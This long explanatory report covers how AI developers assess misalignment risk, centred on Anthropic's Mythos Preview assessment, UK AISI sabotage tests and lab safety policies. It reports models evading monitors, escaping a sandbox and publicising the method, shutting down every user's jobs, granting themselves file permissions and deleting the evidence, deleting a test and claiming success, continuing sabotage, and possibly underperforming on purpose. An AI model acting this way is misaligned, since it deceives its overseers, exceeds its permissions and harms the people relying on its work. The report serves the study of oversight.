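| Running an unmonitored copy inside Anthropic | Weak that it would not start one, moderate that it would not use one for harm | Monitoring: weak. Staff noticing the computing use: weak |

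Anthropic rated nothing in the table as strong. It reached "very low" by combining moderate and weak protections, which works only if they don't all fail together, and some of them could. Anthropic's trust in both its alignment tests and its monitoring depends partly on the claim that Mythos Preview is bad at keeping secrets. If that claim is wrong, a hostile model could pass the tests and then get past the monitors.

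### The evidence and the confidence in it

Anthropic argues that its previous models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, could not have hidden a consistent bad goal through so much real use. Because no such goal came to light, it concludes that similar training probably produces models without one. Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was unusually large. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* calls the argument weak. This evidence takes little extra work to gather, since customers and staff generate it by using the models, but it loses value when a developer makes fast progress.

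**Monitoring of training.** Anthropic rated the reassurance from its training process as moderately strong. It used Opus 4.6 to summarise several hundred thousand training transcripts and flag surprising behaviour. In about 0.05% of training episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions to download data that would shortcut its task. It succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes and used the access only for the task.

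Anthropic also tested a key part of its training monitor on known examples, and the monitor reliably caught about 90% of the reward hacks. Anthropic then let Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of detected hacks up to 50 times each while reading the monitor's reasoning, and about 40% of these hacks dropped below the alarm threshold. Anthropic considers that test unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against the monitor. A more basic limit is that some kinds of misalignment may leave no sign in the training data.

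**Tests of relevant abilities.** These tests measured whether Mythos Preview could hide bad behaviour if it tried. In SHADE-Arena, a model gets an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and has to finish both without alerting a monitor. With long written reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. In another test, it had to perform a harmless action 1% of the time, because a model with that skill could misbehave too rarely for testers to notice. It never performed the action in 4,000 attempts unless testers gave it a source of randomness or a method for producing one.

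Anthropic called this moderately strong evidence that the model could not reliably carry out complex covert tasks. As in Google DeepMind's scheming case, though, a model could do badly on purpose. Opus 4.6 beat Mythos Preview on two of these tests, which is odd because Opus 4.6 is the weaker model. Anthropic thought deliberate underperformance was unlikely, but it found one transcript from a different test in which Mythos Preview chose a worse-scoring answer to look less suspicious.

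Anthropic audited Mythos Preview's behaviour in about 1,150 scenarios. An investigator model played the user, made up tool results and rewound conversations to try other approaches, and a judge model scored the behaviour on several dozen measures. Anthropic ran the set twice, once with Opus 4.6 as investigator and judge and once with Mythos Preview in both roles, and found no sign that Mythos Preview favoured itself. Mythos Preview's deception scores were less than half those of Opus 4.6.

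Anthropic distinguishes a model with one consistent bad goal from a model that behaves badly only in narrow circumstances. An audit is more likely to find the first kind, because the goal affects the model's behavior in most situations and testers have many chances to notice it. The second kind may behave well in every scenario the testers think of, so Anthropic relied more on records of real internal use to find narrow faults.

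Anthropic found no hidden goal and considered three explanations: the model had none, it had concealed one, or it had one that the tests never triggered. Tests of the model's ability to act covertly made concealment less likely, and records of real use made an untriggered goal less likely. Anthropic concluded with moderate confidence that Mythos Preview would not attempt any of the six pathways.

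A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the monitors that review the model's work inside Anthropic. The best attack strategy got past them almost every time. Anthropic still expected the monitors to catch most misbehaviour, because Mythos Preview had no information about their weaknesses and no chance to practise evading them. That protection would fail if a description of the weaknesses leaked into a later model's training data, so Anthropic removed the details from the public version.

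### A 24-hour test that missed the main problem

Before letting staff use the first version of Mythos Preview as an agent, Anthropic held it back for 24 hours of alignment testing, the first time it had done so. A team from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. They found no evidence of consistent bad goals and recommended going ahead.

Over the following weeks, staff saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. In one, testers asked the model to break out of a sandbox, and it did, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. In another, a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job, and it shut down every user's jobs. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete its assigned tasks by unacceptable means and that it had no separate goal.

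The 24-hour test missed the most worrying behaviour because it was rare and appeared in long sessions on real, connected computers, which the automated investigator could not imitate well. Anthropic plans to repeat the test for future models and run more of it in the software its staff use. Anthropic discovered the behaviour in Mythos Preview through real use, when the model already had access to Anthropic's systems.

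### What interpretability added

A model's written reasoning can leave out what it is doing, so Anthropic also looked at the numbers the model computes as it works. The simplest tool is a probe. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how researchers get a model to process many texts about cats and average its internal activity to find a direction in the space of possible activity. A probe measures how strongly new activity points in that direction. To make a probe for the model's suspicion that it is being tested, Anthropic compared prompts that announced a test with matching prompts that did not.

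In steering, researchers add the same direction to the model's internal activity while it runs, or subtract it, and observe how the model's behaviour changes. This can show whether an internal pattern helps cause a behaviour, whereas a probe can show only that the two occur together.

Anthropic also used two tools that are more complicated. A sparse autoencoder breaks the model's internal activity into "features", each of which tends to respond to a recognisable idea. An activation verbaliser is a copy of the model that Anthropic trained to describe this activity in ordinary language.

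These tools revealed signs of rule-breaking and concealment that were missing from the written record. In one training task, the model used macros despite instructions forbidding them, then added an unused variable named "No_macro_used", set to true. Its text contained no explanation, but the verbaliser's descriptions of that moment included a trick to mislead code checkers. In another task, the model broke a working test, deleted the test file and reported success. Its text never mentioned grading, but the verbaliser's output referred to a grader across about 10% of the transcript.

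In a third case, from ordinary work at Anthropic, the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it wrote code that granted the permission and then deleted itself. The model wrote in a code comment that the deletion was to keep later file comparisons tidy. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active during the clean-up, and the verbaliser's output described it as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

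In this case, evidence from inside the model changed the interpretation of an ambiguous act. Without it, a reviewer might have accepted the comment. All the cases came from early versions, and Anthropic found no clear cover-ups in the final version.

The tools have several weaknesses. The verbaliser can make details up, so Anthropic trusts an idea more if it recurs at many points in a transcript. In the deleted-test case, the autoencoder showed a feature for knowingly breaking rules but none for graders. Anthropic suspects that the autoencoder had not learned a feature for graders. If so, a missing feature is poor evidence that the corresponding thought is missing. Anthropic also did not test whether the hidden references to graders affected the model's behaviour.

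An active feature can even suggest the opposite of what the model will do. In one session, the model searched a computer's memory for credentials it was not supposed to have, and a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. When Anthropic strengthened this feature, the model often refused to continue. When Anthropic weakened it, the model did the task by ordinary means. The feature seems to represent both a risky act and an aversion to it, so monitoring the feature alone would not reveal whether the model was about to take the risky action or stop.

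Interpretability is therefore better at explaining a known incident than at showing that a model is not deceptive. To show this, a developer would need to know how often the signs of deception appear in harmless work and how often a deceptive model fails to show them.

### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

Anthropic used the verbaliser to estimate how often Mythos Preview suspected a test without saying so, leaving out scenarios that openly mentioned testing. In the remaining scenarios, 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of being tested, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous.

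The figure depends heavily on the unit of measurement. About 29% of conversations contained some unspoken awareness, as did more than half of full investigations, each of which can include dozens of conversations. A developer comparing two models has to use the same unit for both. In 465 transcripts of real coding work, only about 0.3% of turns showed such awareness, so the tool was not flagging it indiscriminately.

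A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and steering can test whether it does. Anthropic subtracted directions associated with test awareness from an early version of the model and repeated its audit. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with people trying to misuse it. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The steered model still behaved better than Opus 4.6 did without steering.

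This is better evidence than the correlations in *SayDo*, because Anthropic kept the scenarios the same and changed only the model's internal activity. Anthropic also steered with unrelated directions, to check that the effect did not come simply from disturbing that activity.

Anthropic has no direct evidence that steering would expose a model that behaved well only in tests. The steering directions might capture only part of the model's awareness of being tested, and Anthropic could not steer much more strongly without garbling the output. It also did not use steering in its most realistic audits, which used real tools and copies of its own code. For these reasons, it relied mainly on records of real use, where there is no test to recognise.

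### Audits of models with planted faults

Anthropic deliberately gives models faults and then looks for them to find out how often its audits miss something. This work began with a 2025 study of hidden objectives.

| Model | Planted fault | Investigators | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Subtle misalignment that researchers had worked hard to make difficult to find | People, using some of the later methods | Found, with its cause |
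| Ten versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Odd behaviours that instructions produced | An automated auditor alone | Found 7 of 10 |
| Four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 | Subtle misalignment from realistic training | The automated audit, then a brief human review | All four scored worse than normal versions |
| Three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Training to undermine Anthropic, with no training to hide it | A person with an automated auditor | Found all three and cleared two harmless models |
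| The most recent test model | Puts flaws into code, but only after several sessions that share a memory file | Anthropic's alignment audit | Missed |

One of the three misses in the second row was a model that quietly did research badly, which is the first of the six pathways. The miss in the last row is more serious, because Anthropic considers the trigger plausible in real use. It points out that its staff did not use the model in that way at the time, so a similar fault in Mythos Preview would have done no harm unless their habits changed. Anthropic's monitoring, a second kind of evidence, covered this gap by catching the faulty model's behaviour, and its training monitor flagged the data that had caused it.

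These results show why a clean audit is hard to interpret. If every safe model passes, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 1 divided by the share of dangerous models that also pass. Suppose the chance of a hidden bad goal was 2% (an invented figure) before the audit.

| Assumed detection rate | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a bad goal after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 79%, the rate for all 19 planted models | 4.75 | 0.4% |
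| 50% | 2 | 1% |
| 0%, if the real fault resembles the most recent one | 1 | 2% |

The 79% pools very different exercises, some of them easy, and all the models named in the table were weaker than Mythos Preview. Nobody knows which row applies to Mythos Preview. Reducing 2% to 0.1% would require a detection rate of about 95%, and demonstrating that rate would take 59 catches in a row, as with OpenAI's monitors.

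Planting more faults would settle the question, but running more audits of the same kind would not. The new faults would be especially useful if they were planted in models as capable as the one awaiting release and designed by people other than the auditors.

### The British sabotage tests

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested early versions of Mythos Preview for one pathway, sabotage of safety research. Its *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes 297 scenarios in which the model works as a research agent inside an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains that some of the research would change or monitor the tested model, while matching tasks concern a different model. Comparing the two shows whether the model behaves differently when the research threatens it.

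Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 never sabotaged the research spontaneously. That rules out frequent sabotage in situations like these, but not rare sabotage. If a model sabotaged one task in 1,000 and the institute ran each scenario once, the institute would have a 74% chance of seeing no sabotage. The same model would sabotage about 100 of 100,000 real tasks.

In a second test, the institute gave each model the record of an unfinished task in which another model had already begun the sabotage. The tested model could report the problem or carry on.

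| Model | Actively continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |

Anthropic reports that an even earlier version of Mythos Preview had continued in 12% of cases. When Mythos Preview continued after a record that included reasoning about sabotage, its output did not match its reasoning 65% of the time, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It would reason about the sabotage and then present its work as harmless, and UK AISI does not know why.

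A model will rarely encounter a half-finished act of sabotage in real work, although one agent could take over a task from another. Anthropic regards the result as a narrow weakness. The result still somewhat weakens the claim that the model would be caught because it cannot keep secrets, since someone reading only the output in these cases would often have missed what was visible in the reasoning.

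When asked, all the models could distinguish the institute's scenarios from real use. Mythos Preview did so with 78% accuracy in one comparison. The institute therefore asks readers to treat its reassuring results with caution.

### Staff, time and tools

Anthropic says the assessment took "many hundreds of hours" of expert time. Staff read hundreds or thousands of transcripts and generated tens or hundreds of thousands more. If the total was 800 hours, the work took about five person-months and cost $75,000 at the invented rate of $15,000 per person-month. Outsiders spent a similar amount of time, four person-months, reviewing Google DeepMind's scheming case. The $75,000 estimate leaves out the computing power and the years of research behind the methods, which probably cost far more.

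The initial delay was only 24 hours, but monitoring takes work for as long as staff use the model. Researchers at Anthropic read about 50 flagged records a week.

Developers have to redo much of the interpretability work for each model. Anthropic trained its autoencoder on a snapshot of Mythos Preview and its verbaliser from an earlier version of the same model. A new model arranges its internal activity differently, so the old tools would not fit. Even within one model, the effects of individual features often changed during the later stages of training. Probes and steering directions are much quicker to remake, because an automated process generates the prompts. The scenarios, audit software and staff experience carry over, although developers have to keep the scenarios secret so that later models do not learn to recognise them.

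The conclusions don't carry over well to new training runs either. Anthropic says that alignment is very sensitive to the details of training and that it will probably repeat the analysis for any new run that could change the result. In the British tests, for example, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 scored 7% and 0% on the same measure, although both came from Anthropic.

### The dispute over interpretability as an investment

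In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that interpretability research was urgent. He called people's lack of understanding of their own AI systems "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Recent advances had convinced him that researchers could succeed at interpretability before models became overwhelmingly powerful, but only if they moved fast enough.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued the same year that interpretability would not reliably find deception. By December 2025 his team had given up its most ambitious goal, a full account of how a model works. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he co-wrote, explains that the team now picks problems that matter directly for safety and measures its progress on them. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda pointed to Anthropic's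 work on test awareness in an earlier Claude model, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

The field's record supports much of his caution. As Astral Codex Ten recounts, researchers had high hopes in 2023 after learning to split a small model's activity into features. Over the next two years, different teams got different features from the same model. Features that seemed to stand for one idea also responded to unrelated text, and lie detectors built on them generally did no better than simpler methods. In March 2026, *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young) still said that practically all useful safety assessments looked at behaviour.

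Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the same direction as Nanda. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that the team's main aim had long been to fully understand the mechanisms inside models. The team now focuses more on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially catching misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

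One reason is that written reasoning is becoming less useful as evidence. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported a similar change in Astra. Another reason is that there are more incidents to investigate. Anthropic has published an assessment of four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Lindsey notes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

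Amodei and Nanda disagree more about what this work can deliver than about whether to fund it. The Mythos Preview assessment supports Nanda's doubt, since nothing in it shows that the tools would find a well-hidden goal. It also gives some support to Amodei's urgency. Anthropic used the tools to detect concealment that the model's text had disguised, and to test whether the model's suspicion was distorting the audits. Behavioural tests could not have done either on their own. As models write down less of what they compute, even a fairly weak view of their internal activity becomes more valuable, because it gives developers information they can no longer get by reading the model's text.

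## What developers and researchers put first

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all combine several kinds of evidence. Their priorities are clearer from what each company requires before a model moves forward, and from what it has given up when safety and speed conflicted, than from a list of the evidence it uses.

### OpenAI's safeguards at each stage

In November 2026, OpenAI explained which safeguards it relies on most at three stages of a model's life. A model has to pass a safety review to move to the next stage.

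| Stage | What the model can reach | Safeguards that carry most weight |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A sandbox without live internet access | Sandboxing, other security measures and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | The wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal systems | Alignment, system-level safeguards and real-time monitoring |
| External deployment | Whatever customers let it use, such as their own computers | Alignment and system-level controls |

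During training, OpenAI knows least about whether a model is aligned, so it restricts what the model can do. Staff can't do much practical work with a model in a sealed environment, so the restrictions have to loosen when they start using it. OpenAI then concentrates on stopping the model from getting around security limits or sending sensitive data where it shouldn't.

Clymer and colleagues predicted a similar move from control to trustworthiness, but expected it to take several generations of models. At OpenAI, much of that move happens within the life of each model. OpenAI therefore needs good alignment evidence by the time employees first use a model as an agent, which may be only weeks after training. Getting good evidence that quickly seems hard, since Anthropic's 24-hour test of Mythos Preview missed the model's most worrying behaviour.

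### The September guidelines for training

OpenAI had already published guidelines for part of the first stage. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment.

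The documentation has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. OpenAI calls alignment training the first line of defence but relies heavily on sandboxing at this stage. These positions are consistent if alignment training reduces how often a model tries something harmful and sandboxing limits the damage from the remaining attempts.

For alignment training, AI agents and people check the training data for tasks that a model could cheat on, and graders penalise attempts to exploit them. Developers also track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and do not proceed if the rate crosses a set threshold. For containment, red teams use versions of the model saved during training to attack the sandbox and every service the model could reach. This would include a shared software service like the one OpenAI's agents took over in June. The guidelines also recommend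 storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them.

Monitors should catch a high share of the known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

The approval process may matter as much as the technical measures. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes a "dissent report", in which someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and separately estimates the risk. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the training run.

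The dissent report helps because vetoes alone offer less protection than they seem to. If three leaders each had a 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw and judged independently, at least one would spot it 87.5% of the time. But they all read the same document, so a flaw it doesn't reveal could easily get past all three.

At OpenAI, the leader responsible for a run also reportedly answers for its safety case in performance reviews. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company has to start its plan for pausing every affected run.

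In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi calls the guidelines a good aspirational list but doubts that following all of them would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. A list of known risks can leave out the one that matters. He also wants attempted misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model abandons it. Otherwise, a developer with good safeguards could record few incidents while its models became more prone to misbehave.

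### What OpenAI's decisions show

Before July, OpenAI sometimes put release dates ahead of security and monitoring. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to keep releases on schedule, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times report. The employees said no new protections followed. A spokesperson said OpenAI took security concerns seriously but recognised "a need to move faster".

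Since then, OpenAI has accepted delays, including about 25 days of pauses in training. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the newer model was more deceptive about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol but was harder to monitor, and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which behaved worse. This suggests that a decline in measured alignment can stop a release more easily than a decline in monitorability, which fits OpenAI's view that alignment is the main protection.

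The decision is weaker evidence about OpenAI's willingness to make sacrifices for safety, because customers dislike a model that lies about its work or exceeds its instructions, and Altman described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business. A harder test would be whether OpenAI would cancel a model that customers liked but that it could not effectively monitor.

OpenAI's commitment to monitorability is also in dispute. By 9 October it had dismissed three safety researchers, who then published an open letter urging it to preserve the ability to monitor advanced models. In Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information and that it invests "significant resources" in monitorability, but gives no amount. It agrees with the researchers that preserving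 monitorability requires a commitment from the whole industry.

### Limits tied to safeguards

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed such a commitment. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, which a company could pass only by showing that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand, which implies that alignment evidence alone would never be enough.

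For the first limit, the proposed criteria focus on monitorability, because OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. Common rules would also keep a company that takes more precautions from falling behind its rivals. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

OpenAI would set them mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests:

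perplexity = 1 ÷ the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that came next

If a model gives one correct token a probability of 50% and the next 12.5%, the geometric mean is 25% and the perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Jakub Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between labs and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

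Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought limiting perplexity would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

If Kaplan is right, the limit could undermine the evidence that OpenAI wants labs to show before passing it. Astra gained more control over its written reasoning during reinforcement learning, so more of that training might make models harder to monitor. But Pachocki partly blames the decline in monitorability on better pretraining, which lets models solve more problems without writing anything down. Perplexity measures pretraining progress fairly directly, so it could still give some warning of that problem.

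### Anthropic's policy without safety levels

Anthropic used to connect tests to safeguards through AI Safety Levels. When a model reached a dangerous level of capability, it needed the protections of the matching safety level. The old policy also required something close to a safety case, which it called an "affirmative case". *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes this requirement under misalignment. The developer had to identify the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels.

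Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in February 2026, replaced the levels with a general requirement for a strong argument that the risk is low. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi describes how this affects testing. The policy no longer covers cyberattacks or radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic now assumes that models can act autonomously, so it doesn't have to test for that ability first. The policy also drops the checkpoints that required new assessments after a certain increase in computing power. Existing protections against biological and chemical misuse continue.

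These changes make inability evidence less central. Once a developer assumes that a model can act on its own, more tests of that ability add little, and the safety argument has to rely on safeguards and on what the model tends to do.

Two documents now guide Anthropic's work. The first is a risk report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months and which covers threats, evidence, safeguards and past decisions. When Anthropic releases a new model, it must also explain how the risks have changed since the last report. For an important internal model, it must do this within 30 days of realising that an update is necessary. The second document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy.

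A risk report can help set priorities by showing where the safety argument is weakest. For example, the Mythos Preview report rated monitoring as weak protection against four of its six pathways to harm, which would be a good reason to add better monitoring to the roadmap. But the roadmap's goals are nonbinding and Anthropic can change them, though it says it will try not to make them less ambitious.

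Thezvi objects that Anthropic's policy has no fixed test that a model must pass before release. The main safeguards against a bad decision are the chief executive, the chief science officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. All of them can stop major advances. A company that judges its own arguments can nearly always find one that convinces it. The old levels at least forced Anthropic to keep its promises or publicly admit breaking them.

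Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic has defended the change, arguing that the new policy still pushes the company to reduce risks, lets it try out safety practices and helps build agreement about the dangers. Cyber tests became outdated quickly, which gives some support to a flexible policy, but a developer could update its tests and still keep a firm rule about what happens when a model fails them.

Competition also affects how much evidence Anthropic requires. Anthropic warns in its policy that the world could become less safe if a careful developer paused while others continued. It makes stronger promises for when it leads the field, and otherwise plans to match competitors' strong safety measures if it can do so without long delays. The same model could therefore need more evidence if a rival fell behind.

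When OpenAI cited its own pauses as a sacrifice for safety, Anthropic said it had separately decided to delay pretraining new frontier models by six weeks, and that this decision did not depend on any safety incident.

### Google DeepMind's thresholds

Google DeepMind still uses capability thresholds to decide what evidence it needs. Under its 2026 framework, a model that reaches a tracked level needs a risk assessment, and a model that reaches a critical level needs a full safety case. Capability tests therefore come first, even though they may no longer be the main support for the argument that a model is safe. *All the lab's AI safety plans* reports that under the 2025 version, a model that reached an "alert threshold" triggered a response plan for internal safety councils to review.

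This order avoids building expensive safeguards for models that don't need them. It works only if the tests give enough warning to build those safeguards and the model isn't underperforming on purpose. Both conditions are harder to meet for scheming than for ordinary skills.

Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that the company combines automated tests with manual attacks by specialist red teams. The company reports a model's advanced capabilities separately from its content safety, meaning whether it produces harmful material. A good refusal rate therefore can't make up for a worrying result on stealth. Anthropic argued in November, according to Kumari, that refusal rates and single questions can miss problems that appear only over a longer conversation.

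### Hazards before evidence

Feakins and colleagues think developers should analyse hazards before choosing any tests. Safety engineers first identify what could go wrong and how, assess each risk, decide how to control and monitor it, and set an acceptable level of risk. The safety case then collects the results of that process over the system's whole life. A developer that starts with the tests it already has may end up with strong evidence about a minor hazard.

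The process can also lead developers to change the system instead of running another test. For example, before building a new architecture, managers might consider whether better performance justifies making the model's reasoning harder to read. If OpenAI faced that choice when designing Astra, a safety case written just before release would have come too late to influence it.

Feakins and colleagues warn against "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision the company has already made. They relate this danger to a criticism by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who thinks safety cases can harm a developer's judgement and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues think a proper safety case would involve gathering evidence throughout development.

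OpenAI's September guidelines partly follow this approach, because they cover training data, graders and research infrastructure. But they treat reinforcement learning separately from the rest of a model's life cycle. Feakins and colleagues object to such divisions because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. The July breach is an example, because the model that drove it had been trained while agents had unauthorised internet access.

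The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) supports the case for starting early. It notes that risks now emerge during development and that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them. A weakness of hazard analysis is that engineers can list the ways a valve might fail more completely than the ways a new kind of model might misbehave, so thezvi's worry about lists applies here too. A developer would have to keep revising its list as incidents revealed new hazards.

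### The difficulty of high assurance

A forum essay written before these policies is more pessimistic. If companies build AI that can outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive work within four years, the essay estimates a less than 20% chance that they will produce high-assurance safety cases. High assurance here means a total existential risk of about 0.25% or less over the life of the company.

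The essay estimates that the chance of scheming would fall only to about 3% even if tests, model internals and experiments with deliberately misaligned models all looked favourable. It puts the chance of getting such favourable evidence at only about 15%. Lowering the estimate from 3% to 0.25% would take further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 12.

Control measures might provide some of that evidence, but the essay estimates a 40% chance that the company couldn't reduce risk tenfold and stay competitive, and a 25% chance that it couldn't do so with a fourfold reduction. Even a tenfold reduction would leave a risk of about 0.3%, slightly above the target. The company would also need security for its model weights at RAND's highest level.

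These figures are personal estimates, and the result depends heavily on the starting point. Someone who put the chance of scheming at 1% would need a ratio of only about 4. The calculation is also cautious because it treats every scheming model as a catastrophe unless other evidence reduces the risk. Even so, the essay describes a real problem for developers, who may get several moderately good results and still be far from the confidence they want.

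The essay also predicts that companies would not stop for years to close the gap, because they would lose their place at the frontier. Responsible companies might even think they could reduce the danger from others by continuing. OpenAI's pauses show that a leading developer will stop for a few weeks, which is consistent with the small delays the essay expects.

The essay therefore favours honest risk analysis over safety cases when development will continue anyway. It values tests that could produce clear evidence of danger or show which safety methods work best. A test is less useful if it can support a safety case but would change nobody's decision if the model failed it.

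### Transparency before safety cases

Other proposals would give outsiders better information before requiring developers to prove that their models are safe. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Dario Amodei wants laws that require risk assessments with independent audits, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside the companies with access similar to employees'. People from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and elsewhere have also called on the government to find out quickly how far companies have automated their own AI research.

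Developers can start being transparent before anyone knows how to write a convincing safety case. A developer that admits it cannot rule out a danger provides useful information, even if it has no solution. Thezvi says risk reports from the leading labs have often revealed embarrassing or alarming facts.

A company that wanted to reveal little could probably satisfy a reporting law with a carefully written document. Transparency doesn't stop a release either, as Astra showed. It helps most when someone has the power to act on the information, which is why thezvi keeps asking who would audit the reports and what would happen after a bad one.

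### Why the priorities differ

Part of the disagreement comes from different expectations about how fast AI will progress. Hazard analysis over a system's whole life makes the most sense when a developer has time to redesign the system. If much stronger models are a year away, simple barriers and quick tests look more attractive.

There is also a dispute about using AI to do some of the safety work. OpenAI expects models to drive most security work soon, which would let its safeguards improve as models do. The forum essay estimates that earlier AI systems might add about six years' worth of research to a four-year period. However, about five of those six years' worth would come from systems powerful enough that they might sabotage the research, so they would need strong safety cases themselves.

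The kind of harm a developer fears affects when it needs safety evidence. If it mainly fears misuse by customers, it can do much of the work just before release, when it limits access and adds safeguards against dangerous requests. The main exception is theft of the weights, which can happen before release. A developer that fears the model itself will cause harm needs protection during training and internal use. The Hugging Face breach made harm by the model itself a more prominent concern at OpenAI.

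People also require different amounts of certainty. The same evidence can be sufficient for one reader and far too weak for another.

| Acceptable chance of danger | Likelihood ratio needed from a starting chance of 3% | From a starting chance of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | About 5 |
| 1% | About 3 | About 25 |
| 0.25% | About 12 | About 100 |

At a 5% threshold, a developer might need only a moderately good alignment assessment or a fourfold to fivefold reduction from control. At 0.25%, it might need several strong, independent kinds of evidence and would have good reason to invest in research that could take years. A developer that never states its threshold can't easily explain why its evidence is enough.

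Which evidence is best depends on who has to believe it. OpenAI's senior leaders can question the researchers directly, while regulators and the public need evidence they can check. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code for general-purpose AI. Anthropic also wrote a compliance framework for California, separate from its own policy.

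In Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI argues that international standards could create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Until such standards exist, a company can satisfy its own leaders with evidence that outsiders would reject.

Evaluators inside the company can narrow this gap, but how far depends on what they may publish. Apollo Research will assess whether OpenAI's training encouraged subversion, whether demanding tests can provoke it, whether models have attempted it in internal use and whether their reasoning would reveal it. Thezvi reports that Apollo can use what employees tell it only if Apollo can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.
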